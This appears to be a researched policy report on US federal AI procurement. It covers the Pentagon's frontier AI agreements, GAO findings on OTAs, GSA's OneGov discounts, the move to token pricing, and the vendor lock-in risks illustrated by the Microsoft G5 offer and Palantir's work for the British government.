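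A competitor challenging one of the frontier AI agreements would rely on the Hydraulics decision. That decision could apply to OpenAI's agreement because the project could lead to a follow-on production agreement, as an OpenAI spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*. The competitor would also have to be an actual or prospective bidder. Percipient.ai lost its case because it did not meet that requirement.

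### What the department committed to the four developers

The Defense Department signed OpenAI's agreement in June 2025. Its notice for the other three, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (Department of Defense, 2025), lists Anthropic, Google Public Sector and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. The same day, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) listed the four recipients as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. xAI therefore almost certainly signed its agreement through AIQ Phase. Its inclusion later drew questions from Congress.

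All four are "fixed amount" agreements, which generally pay set sums for completed work and don't reimburse a company's costs. The department obligated $1,999,998 under each one at signing, for a total of just under $8 million, or 1% of the $800 million in combined ceilings.

Many early reports treated the ceiling as the size of the deal. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported the smaller obligation but contrasted the award with large IT contracts that guarantee only a small part of their advertised value. On the public evidence so far, OpenAI's agreement looks much like those contracts.

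There is little public data on later spending. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page that republishes federal data on OpenAI's agreement, showed total obligations of $1,999,999 in June 2026, a dollar more than at signing. The Defense Department's entries usually reach the public database about 90 days late, so the page could have missed recent payments. The department could also have paid for related work under another agreement. For example, U.S. Cyber Command signed a one-year prototype OTA with OpenAI for "AI platform training" in October 2025 and obligated the full $3.5 million, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That is 75% more than the public data showed for the agreement with the $200 million ceiling.

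The department had estimated that OpenAI would finish its work in July 2026. By the end of March, according to HigherGov, the department had moved the agreement's end date from June 15, 2026 to June 15, 2027, so it didn't have to choose in summer 2026 between ending the prototype and moving to production. The other developers may have had two years from the start. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement, and soon after the Anthropic and Google agreements were signed, HigherGov's entries for them (*HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590013*) listed an end date of July 14, 2027.

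The same data lists the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreements as "competed" through a "program solicitation". If that is right, the agreements meet one of the two requirements for a production award without a new competition. The entries don't give the number of bidders, so they are weak evidence of how much competition the companies faced.

### What the developers agreed to do

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of documents on the four awards, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes agreements that cover much more than access to a model. The developers agreed to build prototypes, brief officials on their models' performance, run simulated crises with them and comment on the department's AI strategy. In return, the department could share test data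 and briefings on military operations.

This mix of work is a reasonable use of an OTA because the department didn't know in advance which applications would succeed. The CDAO also wanted "agentic workflows", in which software carries out a series of steps with limited supervision. A schedule order for a fixed number of ChatGPT licenses would not have covered this joint exploration.

The agreements also called for the developers to advise the department on a market in which they were sellers, for example by forecasting the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the work. The department needs the developers' knowledge, since few outsiders know what a company plans to release next, but it should have someone else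 check any forecasts it relies on.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and the Defense Department amended their agreement to allow use of the company's models on classified networks and to have OpenAI engineers work alongside military staff. A few days later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they amended it again to add protections against domestic surveillance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that serving intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would require a further modification.

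The department moved OpenAI's models onto classified networks by amending a prototype agreement. A large production award requires extra approval and notice to Congress. An amended prototype agreement can bring a model close to regular use without meeting those requirements, although the agreement's own ceiling still limits spending.

Outsiders may not know which terms are in force. Amendment P00003, which the government released, described OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation and later said it was not final. The department also denied that any active contract with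 OpenAI contained the phrase. OpenAI's account may well be right, but the government had not released the correct version when the article appeared in September 2026. If the terms were a standard FAR clause, anyone could at least look up the usual wording.

Anthropic refused to sign an amendment for classified networks unless the amendment prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, a decision that a federal judge overturned in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the department had canceled Anthropic's $200 million agreement. It is unclear whether the department formally terminated the agreement, because HigherGov's entry predates the dispute. The department can terminate an ordinary FAR contract for its own convenience, but its rights under an OTA depend on what the two sides negotiated.

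### What GAO found about OTAs

GAO published the most thorough recent study of OTAs in September 2025, as report GAO-25-107546. Its auditors compared federal procurement data for fiscal years 2021 to 2024 with the department's reports to Congress. They also interviewed officials and examined 18 weapon programs that used prototype OTAs, involving missiles, artillery, air defense and satellites. The study left out research OTAs, and GAO warned that the 18 programs don't represent all OTAs. The findings about data apply directly to the AI awards, but the lessons from the weapon programs should be applied with more caution.

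The department's obligations for prototypes and production grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. They were nearly $17 billion in 2021, including $3.4 billion for the response to COVID-19, then fell to about $12 billion in 2022 before rising again. Over the four years that GAO studied, obligations totaled $62.9 billion, 90% of it for prototypes.

The department doesn't know how often this money leads to something that troops can use. It tracks production OTAs, which received about $2 billion in 2024, but it has no reliable way to track prototypes that move to standard FAR contracts. For its 2023 report to Congress, the department asked its offices to collect the information by hand. They identified 48 such contracts, but GAO found that only seven were FAR production contracts. Most of the rest were OTAs, which were included because officials had accidentally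 left a field out of the form.

This is a serious gap because FAR contracts were the most common next step among the programs GAO examined. Ten of the 18 had moved to them for further development and production or planned to. Two planned to use the power to award production without a new competition, two planned to deliver their systems through prototype OTAs alone, and four had no settled path, including an artillery program the Army had canceled. The best single-office figure comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, which moved 62 of 450 prototypes, about 14%, into production between 2016 and 2023. A low rate is not necessarily bad, since a good prototype program should reject some ideas, but nobody can tell sensible rejections from wasted money without department-wide data.

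GAO recommended that the department track the FAR contracts systematically and report more accurately which companies do the work when it awards OTAs through consortia. These are groups of companies and universities that compete for projects. The department agreed, but GAO still listed both recommendations as open in January 2026. If a frontier AI prototype leads to a standard contract before that tracking is in place, Congress may have trouble linking the contract to the prototype.

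### Speed and new entrants against accountability

The evidence that OTAs save time is good but limited. Space Force officials told GAO that an OTA helped them cut two to three months from a selection process they expected to take five, partly by replacing standard written proposals with oral presentations. Officials on both programs that planned noncompetitive production awards said the main benefit was being able to skip a second competition. Saving a few months could let the department test the current version of an AI model instead of an old one.

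It is harder to show that OTAs bring in new companies. About 94% of the department's OTA obligations from 2021 to 2024 went to agreements with significant nontraditional participation, but a traditional contractor can lead such a project and keep most of the money. The department doesn't know how much of the roughly $59 billion went to nontraditional companies. The frontier AI awards gave OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI direct agreements with the department, which is some evidence for the policy. But the awards are a poor example of lowering barriers for small entrants, since HigherGov lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as large businesses.

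Critics of OTAs worry most about cost and control. One official who had signed a production OTA told GAO that the government would have negotiated a better deal under the FAR, because the contractor would have had to reveal more about its costs. Army officials wanted to use OTAs for production on some programs, but their leaders said the programs were too expensive. OTAs also depend heavily on the negotiator's judgment, and one part of the department turned down some requests for production OTAs because it lacked experienced staff.

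The largest production OTA that GAO describes is the Army's 10-year agreement with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets, worth up to $21.9 billion. The headsets had hardware and software problems, and the Army scaled the program back. It had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025. An ordinary contract wouldn't have fixed the headsets, and officials told GAO that even a well-written OTA can't make up for poor planning.

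The same officials thought that commercial products were better candidates for production OTAs than complex new weapons. AI models fit the first category fairly well, and the government's known financial risk from the four awards has been small. The stronger objection is that the department could follow a few million dollars of prototype work with a very large production award without inviting new offers, in a market where the best model can change within months. It could instead hold a new competition before any large production award, which would preserve most of the benefit of the fast start.

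Congress has considered a bill, the FoRGED Act, that would let the department award production OTAs for emerging or proven technology without a prototype first. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 did not make that change to section 4022. Lawmakers were still working on the 2027 act in October 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent the armed services committees its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Contracting officials told GAO that the proposal could attract more new companies but would require careful vetting, because no prototype would show whether the technology met the department's needs.

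## What agencies pay, from one dollar in 2025 to discounted tokens in 2026

The Defense Department pays developers to build prototypes through its agreements. An agency that just wants a working chatbot can order one at the prices GSA has negotiated under OneGov. The first round of those prices, starting in August 2025, set flat fees of a dollar or less, and the second, starting in October 2026, discounts tokens.

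### The offers

The dates below include every extension up to early December 2026.

| Developer and product | Price and unit | Dates | Eligible buyers | Limits and exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | August 2025 to September 30, 2026 | Federal agencies | Free use of advanced models for 60 days only; extra support cost more |
| Anthropic, Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 per agency | August 2025 to October 31, 2026 | Federal civilian agencies, Congress and the courts | Haiku and Sonnet models only |
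| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | August 2025 to February 28, 2027 | Federal agencies | Cloud services cost extra, at a discount |
| xAI, Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | September 2025 to March 2027 | Federal agencies | Higher usage limits require an upgrade |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | November 2025 to March 2027 | Federal agencies | None listed |
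| Microsoft, Copilot | Free for the first year | Vary by product | Federal agencies | Later years cost money, at a discount |
| Meta, Llama models | Free to download | No end date | Anyone | Agencies pay for the computers that run them |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT (second offer) | 50% off tokens, no license fee | October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028 | Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments | Agencies pay for all use |
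| Anthropic, Claude (second offer) | 40% off tokens | October 27, 2026 to January 2029 | Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments | Discount through cloud providers to follow later |

The end date for Perplexity has changed. GSA (2025) announced an 18-month term in November 2025, which would run to May 2027. In spring 2026 its list showed April 30, 2027, and by late November 2026 GSA was giving the date as March. An agency that relies on the tool should get the end date in writing.

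### What a dollar bought

The first offers covered less than the announcements suggested. According to Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*, the dollar paid for a "core" version of ChatGPT. Advanced models required credits, and "unlimited" use for the first 60 days meant 100 million credits. After that, agencies could buy more in packs. Every subscription ended on September 30, 2026, so an agency's dollar bought more than 13 months of access if it joined when the offer opened, but less than two if it joined in August 2026.

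GSA promised "frontier models with continuous updates" for Claude, but Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* limited the offer to the Haiku and Sonnet models, leaving out Opus, the larger model Anthropic was selling at the time. Claude for Government also lacked Anthropic's coding agent for most of the period. Anthropic made a version with coding and agent features generally available on September 30, 2026, a month before the dollar price ended.

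GSA (2025) announced that the xAI offer included Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and help from xAI engineers in getting started. Agencies that wanted higher usage limits or a subscription aligned with FedRAMP had to upgrade. Perplexity's product is different because it uses models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so an agency could use some of Perplexity's competitors' models for 25 cents.

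Microsoft and Meta offered AI at no charge, but both offers leave an agency with other bills. GSA's *OneGov IT*, its list of offers as of spring 2026, lists the free year of Copilot as part of a package of discounts on Microsoft's cloud and office software. Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, so GSA had no price to negotiate, but an agency that runs Llama itself needs computers and staff.

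### Anthropic's dollar was per agency

GSA originally announced Anthropic's offer as "Access for $1 Per Agency", and MeriTalk reported the same unit that day. Carahsoft, which took the orders, priced the offer per organization, and its *GSA OneGov Initiative* still gave that unit after the end date had moved from August 10 to September 30, 2026. But Anthropic called it a "$1/month" offer in its answers to common questions, and later news reports, including *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) and *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026), gave the price as $1 per user.

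The seller's terms are the best evidence, so Claude's price was almost certainly $1 per agency until at least the end of September. The confusion may come from GSA's website, which in spring 2026 also listed ChatGPT at "$1 per user", although GSA had announced that offer as $1 per agency. The unit is less certain for October, the last month of the Claude offer, because GSA could have changed it when it extended the deal.

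For an agency with 1,000 users, the three versions come to $1, $1,000 or, if Anthropic meant a dollar per user each month, $12,000 a year. All three are far below the $720,000 a year the agency would pay at Anthropic's standard price for Claude for Government, $60 per seat per month. The unit matters more for purchasing rules, because agencies must compare sellers for orders above the micro-purchase threshold, which rose from $10,000 to $15,000 on October 1, 2025. At $1 per user, an agency with more than 15,000 users would have exceeded it.

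### The move to tokens

On September 10, 2026, GSA announced a second deal with OpenAI, which gives agencies a 50% discount on token-based use for 27 months. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try AI before committing to a long-term purchase. She called charging by use "the next logical step" now that agencies were making AI part of their regular operations.

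Under OpenAI's OneGov deal, agencies pay no platform fee and make no minimum commitment. OpenAI waived its normal license fee of $15 per user per month, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that the deal covers OpenAI's newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, and some half-price access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity platform.

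GSA posted further terms on its website, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI must give GSA data on use and savings, and the agreement has a checkpoint after one year. The terms also include "most-favored pricing protections", which usually promise a buyer a price at least as good as other customers get. Their value depends on which customers are included in the comparison.

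Anthropic followed on October 27 with a 40% discount on Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API, which connects programmers' own software to the models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). Agencies could get the discount immediately from Anthropic or through the GSA schedule, and Anthropic planned to extend it to purchases through cloud companies in the following months.

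OpenAI's discount is bigger, but ChatGPT isn't necessarily cheaper, because 40% off a low list price can cost less than 50% off a high one. GSA promised "stable, discounted pricing", but a percentage discount doesn't fix the price, because developers set the list prices of new models. If OpenAI released a model at twice the old one's list price, an agency with a 50% discount would pay the old model's full list price.

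It is also unclear whether Anthropic still charges agencies for seats. Its standard price for Claude Enterprise was $20 per seat per month plus tokens. Claude for Government cost $60 per seat, with usage limits but no token charges, so a discount on tokens alone would have saved its users nothing. GSA describes the new offer as 40% off tokens. Anthropic applies the 40% to both products and tells agencies they can pay for what they use. This suggests, but doesn't confirm, that it has dropped the seat fees.

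Google has kept its flat price so far. Its original deal was "valid through 2026", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*, but GSA listed the 47-cent price for Gemini as lasting only 12 months. In September 2026 Google extended the price to November 15. GSA's website showed no further extension until November 17, when the end date became February 28, 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). GSA has announced no price for March, halfway through the fiscal year.

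States have begun to use the token prices too. On December 4, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants* an agreement with California that gives state agencies and local governments half off usage with no monthly platform fee.

### What 1,000 users would cost

An agency with 1,000 users would pay $191,000 a year for ChatGPT Enterprise at the old schedule price of $191 per user, but $1 under the first OneGov offer.

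The token bill depends on how people use the model. The examples here use the same invented list prices as before, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and assume 250 workdays a year. A light user asks five short questions a day. The model reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500 for each, which costs 1.2 cents a question, or $15 a year. A heavy user runs a coding agent that reads 2 million tokens and writes 50,000 a day, which costs $6.75 a day, or about $1,690 a year.

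| Who uses the model | List price | With 50% off | With 40% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 light users | $15,000 | $7,500 | $9,000 |
| 900 light users and 100 heavy users | $182,250 | $91,125 | $109,350 |
| 1,000 heavy users | $1,687,500 | $843,750 | $1,012,500 |

With light use, half-price tokens cost about 4% as much as the old licenses. The two cost the same when the average user uses tokens worth $382 a year at list prices. A heavy user would reach that amount in 57 working days. In the mixed agency, the 100 heavy users account for 93% of the bill, so the budget depends mostly on how many people start using agents.

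Every figure in the table is far higher than $1, but part of the increase pays for usage that the $1 offer didn't cover. That offer did not include unlimited use of agents, so an agency with 1,000 heavy users would have had to buy credits under it too.

The uncertainty about Anthropic's seat fee matters most to light users. If the agency still had to pay $20 per seat per month, the seats would cost $240,000 a year and the tokens only $9,000.

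### How GSA might have reached $1.4 billion in savings

GSA's estimate of OneGov savings rose from $1.2 billion in mid-July 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Mike Lynch*) to more than $1.6 billion four weeks later (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*). In September, GSA put the total at about $1.68 billion. It attributed about $1.4 billion of that to AI agreements that had expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

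GSA didn't explain how it calculated the $1.4 billion when it announced the figure. Dividing the total by 3.5 million employees gives $400 each, more than twice the old schedule price for a year of ChatGPT. The total can be compared with several baselines that use standard prices.

| What agencies would otherwise have bought | Cost |
|---|---|
| A year of ChatGPT at $191 for 1 million employees | $191 million |
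| A year of ChatGPT at $191 for 3.5 million employees | $669 million |
| Two years of ChatGPT at $191 for 3.5 million employees | $1.34 billion |
| A year each of ChatGPT at $191 and Claude Enterprise seats at $240 for 3.5 million employees | $1.51 billion |
| A year of Claude for Government at $720 for 3.5 million employees | $2.52 billion |

GSA could have come close to $1.4 billion by assuming that every employee would otherwise have had two paid subscriptions, or one for two years. It could instead have assumed fewer people and a more expensive product, or counted the free year of Copilot. It may also have included Amazon's OneGov offer, which it lists as a "cloud & AI platform" with up to $1 billion in credits. If GSA counted much of that as AI savings, the average per employee would mean very little.

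GSA's count of 3.5 million employees is also surprisingly high. The federal government has roughly two million civilian employees outside the Postal Service and about 1.3 million people on active military duty, so GSA must have counted almost everyone who could get access, or counted some people more than once because they had access to several products.

Savings are the difference between what agencies would have spent without the deal and what they did spend. Multiplying the list price by the number of eligible staff instead gives the cost of buying everyone a license at full price. Suppose an agency with 10,000 employees would have bought 500 ChatGPT licenses for $95,500. If it pays $1 to cover everyone, it saves $95,499. The list-price method would put the savings at $1.91 million, 20 times as much.

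The other 9,500 employees may well benefit from the tool, which is a good argument for the offer, but the agency did not save money on licenses it would never have bought. Large customers also rarely pay list price, and few agencies would pay for both ChatGPT and Claude for the same person. A proper estimate would subtract what agencies spent on credits, training and support to make the cheap licenses useful. The true savings are probably well below $1.4 billion, but outsiders cannot tell how far below without GSA's method and the agencies' earlier spending plans.

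Anthropic's estimate that its new discounts will save the government $1 billion has a similar problem. At 40% off, saving $1 billion would take $2.5 billion of use at list prices, so governments would still pay Anthropic $1.5 billion, or about $55 million a month over the roughly 27 months until January 2029. The estimate includes state and local customers and is better read as a sales forecast.

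### Orders and actual use

GSA has not published the number of agency orders for each offer. The public contract database probably doesn't have it either, because agencies generally don't have to report purchases below the micro-purchase threshold, and the offers' low prices can keep orders under it.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT through its existing agreements. Its new offer extends eligibility to about 23 million people across all levels of government. Both figures measure access rather than use.

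Anthropic's figures are closer to actual use. It says about 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude, and that use in federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. The number of people using Claude for Government each week rose about eightfold from February to October 2026. Anthropic gave no starting numbers, so the October count could be 8,000 users or 800,000. February is also an awkward baseline, because President Trump told agencies on February 27 to stop using the company's technology.

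Token billing should improve the data, because a developer has to measure use to charge for it. If GSA publishes the figures that OpenAI must now give it, outsiders will see how many of those million employees use ChatGPT, and how much.

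## Why developers discount, and how agencies become dependent

A company that charges a whole department a dollar for software listed at $191 per user expects to gain something besides the dollar. Critics of the OneGov AI deals think the developers wanted to win customers who would build their work around the models and then have to pay much more. GSA thinks the cheap year let agencies find out what the tools were worth before spending much money on them. Both explanations fit the move to token prices in October 2026. Which is more convincing depends partly on what the developers stood to gain and how hard it is for agencies to leave.

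### What the developers stood to gain

The developers have said little about why their prices were so low. When OpenAI signed its second deal, Altman said AI tools could make government more efficient, strengthen cybersecurity and improve services, as Will reported. An OpenAI spokesperson came closer to giving a commercial reason in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), saying that the program had helped agencies understand the tools and "plan for continued use". Anthropic did not answer FedScoop's questions about renewals, and Google sent links to examples of agencies using Gemini. Most of what follows is therefore inference by outsiders, some of it better supported than the rest.

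The most obvious motive for discounting is later revenue. Shadid argued in *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* that the developers were copying Palantir and SpaceX, which started with cheap pilots and later won large long-term contracts. The renewal terms are better evidence, because they show that the sellers expected agencies to start paying. In August 2026, Carahsoft told agencies on its Gemini page that they "must renew at a per user price" when the promotion ended, and its ChatGPT page described renewal prices in tiers based on the number of users. In the end, OpenAI charged by the token instead, and Google kept its 47-cent price.

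The developers may also have been matching each other. GSA announced Anthropic's dollar offer six days after OpenAI's, and Google, xAI and Perplexity then each offered slightly lower prices. A saving of 75 cents is too small to matter to a department, so the undercutting makes sense mainly as publicity. Even a developer that doesn't expect lock-in may make such an offer because it worries that millions of federal employees will learn to use a rival's product.

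Light users are also cheap to serve. At the invented list prices used earlier, a light user would use about $15 worth of tokens a year, so a million of them would use $15 million worth, and serving them would cost the developer less than that. The offers also excluded much of the expensive use, including heavy use of the most advanced models. No developer has given low cost as a reason for its discount or published what its offer cost, but one would expect limits like these from a company trying to keep its loss small.

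There is less evidence for the other motives. Having a federal customer may reassure banks, hospitals and state governments, and both OpenAI and Anthropic opened their second offers to states and cities. But no source shows that a dollar deal won either company a specific sale elsewhere. Federal customers can also help a company get security authorization, because FedRAMP traditionally required an agency to sponsor a product. ChatGPT Enterprise received its authorization about six months after the dollar offer began. That timing is consistent with OpenAI discounting to gain authorization, but it would have wanted the authorization anyway.

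Developers may also have offered discounts to win political goodwill. GSA announced that Anthropic's offer would "help cement U.S. leadership in AI innovation". The Tech Policy Press commentary *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks to Public Procurement* links the dollar deals to the administration's AI Action Plan and its view of AI as a race in which speed matters most. Developers had good reasons to please an administration that was making decisions about AI regulation and data centers. If Anthropic hoped to gain goodwill, it didn't get much, since President Trump told agencies to stop using its products about six months after the offer.

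### When a cheap year pays for itself

A switching cost is anything a buyer loses by changing suppliers. For an agency that uses a chatbot, it includes retraining staff, rewriting prompts, reconnecting software, repeating security reviews and correcting mistakes made during the change. Because of these costs, sellers tend to offer new customers a bargain and charge more once leaving has become expensive. In the 1980s the economist Paul Klemperer worked out how switching costs affect prices, and he and Joseph Farrell surveyed the research in 2007.

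The seller's decision comes down to an inequality. A cheap first year pays if

L < p × [m/(1 + r) + m/(1 + r)² + … + m/(1 + r)ⁿ]

where L is the loss in the first year, p is the chance that the customer stays, m is the yearly profit margin afterwards, n is the number of years the customer stays and r is the discount rate, which makes later money worth less than money today. The table uses invented figures for one agency, with three paid years and a discount rate of 10%.

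| Invented case | First-year loss | Later margin per year | Present value of three years' margins | Chance of retention needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use and ordinary renewal price | $300,000 | $200,000 | $497,000 | 60% |
| Light use in the first year | $100,000 | $200,000 | $497,000 | 20% |
| Developer raises the price at renewal | $300,000 | $300,000 | $746,000 | 40% |
| Rivals keep the renewal price low | $300,000 | $80,000 | $199,000 | The offer loses money even if the agency stays |

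The light-use case shows why a developer might make the offer even if it isn't at all sure it will keep the customer. The last case shows how much the developer's return depends on competition at renewal, because an agency that can easily switch suppliers won't pay enough to cover the early loss.

Strictly, the developer should count only the extra chance of retention that the discount creates. Suppose an agency had a 30% chance of becoming a paying customer anyway, and the discounted year raises that to 70%. In the table's first case, the extra 40 percentage points are worth about $199,000, so the offer loses money even though 70% is above the break-even figure.

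Switching costs don't necessarily make buyers worse off over the whole life of a product. If several sellers expect large profits from locked-in customers, they compete for those customers with bigger initial discounts, which give buyers some of the later profit in advance. This works best for buyers who look ahead. But the government official who accepts a one-dollar offer may have changed jobs by the time of the renewal, and Congress appropriates money for the renewal in a different year.

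GSA faced the buyer's side of this problem in the 1970s, when it chose the winning bids for most large federal computer purchases. Agencies complained that it ignored the cost of converting their programs to run on a different maker's mainframe. Representative Jack Brooks, whose law had given GSA this power, wanted more competition and fewer purchases from existing suppliers. GSA also couldn't easily tell whether an agency was exaggerating its conversion costs. At the end of the decade, GSA gave in and began adding its own estimates of these costs to bids from suppliers whose machines were incompatible.

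Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, showed that the old policy had some merit. To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose 100 offices each need a computer, and changing makers costs an office $5,000. Each computer costs one maker $100,000 to supply and its rival $110,000. If GSA ignores switching costs, the lower-cost maker can win every office by bidding just under $110,000. If GSA counts them, that maker can charge its existing customers almost $115,000, because leaving would cost them another $5,000. To win the rival's customers, it has to charge about $105,000, because they would also pay $5,000 to switch.

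If 90 of the offices already use the cheaper maker, the government pays an average of $110,500 when it ignores switching costs and $114,500 when it counts them. If only 10 do, the two figures swap, because ignoring the costs forces 90 offices to switch. Cabral and Greenstein also tried counting part of the costs, and in one of their examples the government did best by counting about a fifth of them.

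In the model, the government gets a better price by committing not to favor the existing supplier, even though some offices would rather not switch. If an agency instead announces that it can't leave, the supplier learns how much more it can charge.

### Microsoft's White House Offer

The best-documented recent case is Microsoft's 2021 offer to federal agencies. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated the offer in 2024 and interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on it. Most of them asked not to be named.

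In late 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had stolen data from several agencies, partly by exploiting a flaw in a Microsoft product. Many federal employees had a Microsoft license called the G3. The company's advanced security tools came only with the G5, whose retail price was nearly 60% higher. Microsoft had tried for years to sell agencies the G5, but they balked at the price, and many already bought similar tools from other companies. Members of Congress accused Microsoft of charging extra for basic security.

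Microsoft responded with a free year of Advanced Audit, a tool for detecting and investigating attacks, but fewer agencies took it up than the company wanted. Steve Faehl, the security leader for Microsoft's federal business, called this a "lesson learned". Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, said customers often don't use a free product, because installing it and retraining staff is a lot of trouble.

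The Biden administration then also asked Microsoft to include the advanced security tools in the government's existing licenses. Microsoft was not willing to give them away permanently, so its president, Brad Smith, led a team that designed a temporary offer. At a White House meeting in August 2021, chief executive Satya Nadella pledged $150 million in technical services. Agencies could have the G5 security upgrades free for up to a year, and Microsoft would send consultants to install them and train employees.

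Microsoft signed agreements with agencies stating that it would receive no payment for the consultants' services. For the upgrades, it added what Faehl called "a 100% discount" to the agencies' existing contracts. The agencies did not hold a competition for either. Some procurement lawyers told ProPublica that the deals sidestepped or possibly broke federal purchasing law. Microsoft said it had complied with the law.

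Former employees said everyone at the company understood that the free year was meant to lead to sales. Wes Anderson, a vice president who oversaw teams working with the Defense Department, asked staff to forecast which customers would be paying for the G5 when the offer ended. One former sales leader said it was "explicit that this was the end game". Salespeople also advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' security products, which the G5 had made redundant. They expected the upgrades to increase the government's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which charges for storage and computing power.

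According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military services, began paying for the G5 at its renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies did too. ProPublica valued the free products and consulting at hundreds of millions of dollars and said Microsoft designed the offer to bring in billions, but it did not report the total agencies paid. At retail prices, a department spending $10 million a year on G3 licenses would pay nearly $16 million for the G5. The security companies Trellix and Proofpoint said they had lost federal business as a result.

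Microsoft said its only goal was to answer an urgent request from the administration. Faehl said there was "no guarantee that agencies would purchase these licenses", and that customers kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products and that the upgrade was crucial to its security. Microsoft first said the White House had reviewed the offer for antitrust problems. Tim Wu, the adviser who had spoken to Smith, denied approving anything, and Microsoft then described their call as an informal conversation.

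This is strong evidence of what Microsoft intended, because several people described the same plan and the company's managers were forecasting the renewals. The evidence that the free year caused the purchases is weaker, because the hack had given every department a reason to spend more on security, and Sondhi, the main named source, now works for Trellix. Still, Microsoft had offered Advanced Audit for free after the same hack, with disappointing results, so adding consultants probably made much of the difference.

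Training makes an AI tool more useful, but it also gives an agency more to lose by switching to another. OpenAI's second OneGov offer includes an OpenAI Academy with training and deployment guidance, according to Bot Mutiny. In a 2026 article comparing the Microsoft offer with the dollar AI deals, ProPublica advised agencies to be wary of free offers and to consider how sharply costs might rise later.

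The comparison has limits, because chatbots are easier to replace than Microsoft's security tools. Those tools were part of a bundle that replaced other companies' products, and removing them meant rebuilding a department's defenses. A department can offer ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini side by side, and employees can switch between them by opening a different window. Software that calls a particular model thousands of times a day is harder to switch, so it is closer to the Microsoft case.

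### A British exit and the old mainframes

The British government had a similar experience with Palantir, though it eventually ended the arrangement. In 2022 the housing ministry urgently needed a system to match Ukrainian refugees with British hosts, and it accepted Palantir's offer to run one free for six months. The ministry later planned to look for another supplier when Palantir's contract expired in 2023, because it thought this might be better value. But after considering a new supplier's start-up costs, the risks of switching and possible problems with quality, it extended Palantir's contract for a year at a cost of £5.5 million, according to UKAuthority's *DLUHC retains Palantir as IT supplier for Homes for Ukraine programme*, which drew on a report by the government's auditors.

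In summer 2024 the ministry began building its own system. It moved three years of sensitive records across in stages, trained local councils and left Palantir in September 2025. By then Palantir had had about three years of paid work. *From emergency to sustainability* (MHCLG, 2026), the ministry's own account, puts the savings in running costs at "millions of pounds a year" but doesn't give the cost of building the replacement, so the net saving is unknown. The case shows that an agency can leave a supplier that started out free if it has good engineers and is willing to spend a year on the job.

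Federal mainframe purchases provide broader evidence, though not about discounts. Greenstein (1993), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, found that agencies were likely to buy from the vendor they already used, and that compatibility with their existing machines also affected the choice. Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, found that long experience with a vendor was one factor in agencies' decisions to skip competition. Some of this loyalty was probably deserved, since agencies also return to suppliers that have served them well, but good service is a less likely explanation for the compatibility finding.

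### Behavioral lock-in

Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, has made the most detailed case against the dollar deals. In a March 2026 paper, she argued that the AI prices make a purchase look exciting and low-risk, while the real costs come later. She had earlier criticized the Microsoft offer in similar terms, telling ProPublica that free services would undermine future competitions.

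Tillipman worries that an agency will come to depend on ChatGPT through habit, even if it could technically replace it. During a cheap year, employees build the tool into their daily work, and the agency may lose some of its ability to do that work without it. At renewal, the agency has to weigh the new price against months of disruption. Tillipman gave a personal example at a webinar in August 2026, saying that having to destroy a Claude account full of projects would be cause to "weep".

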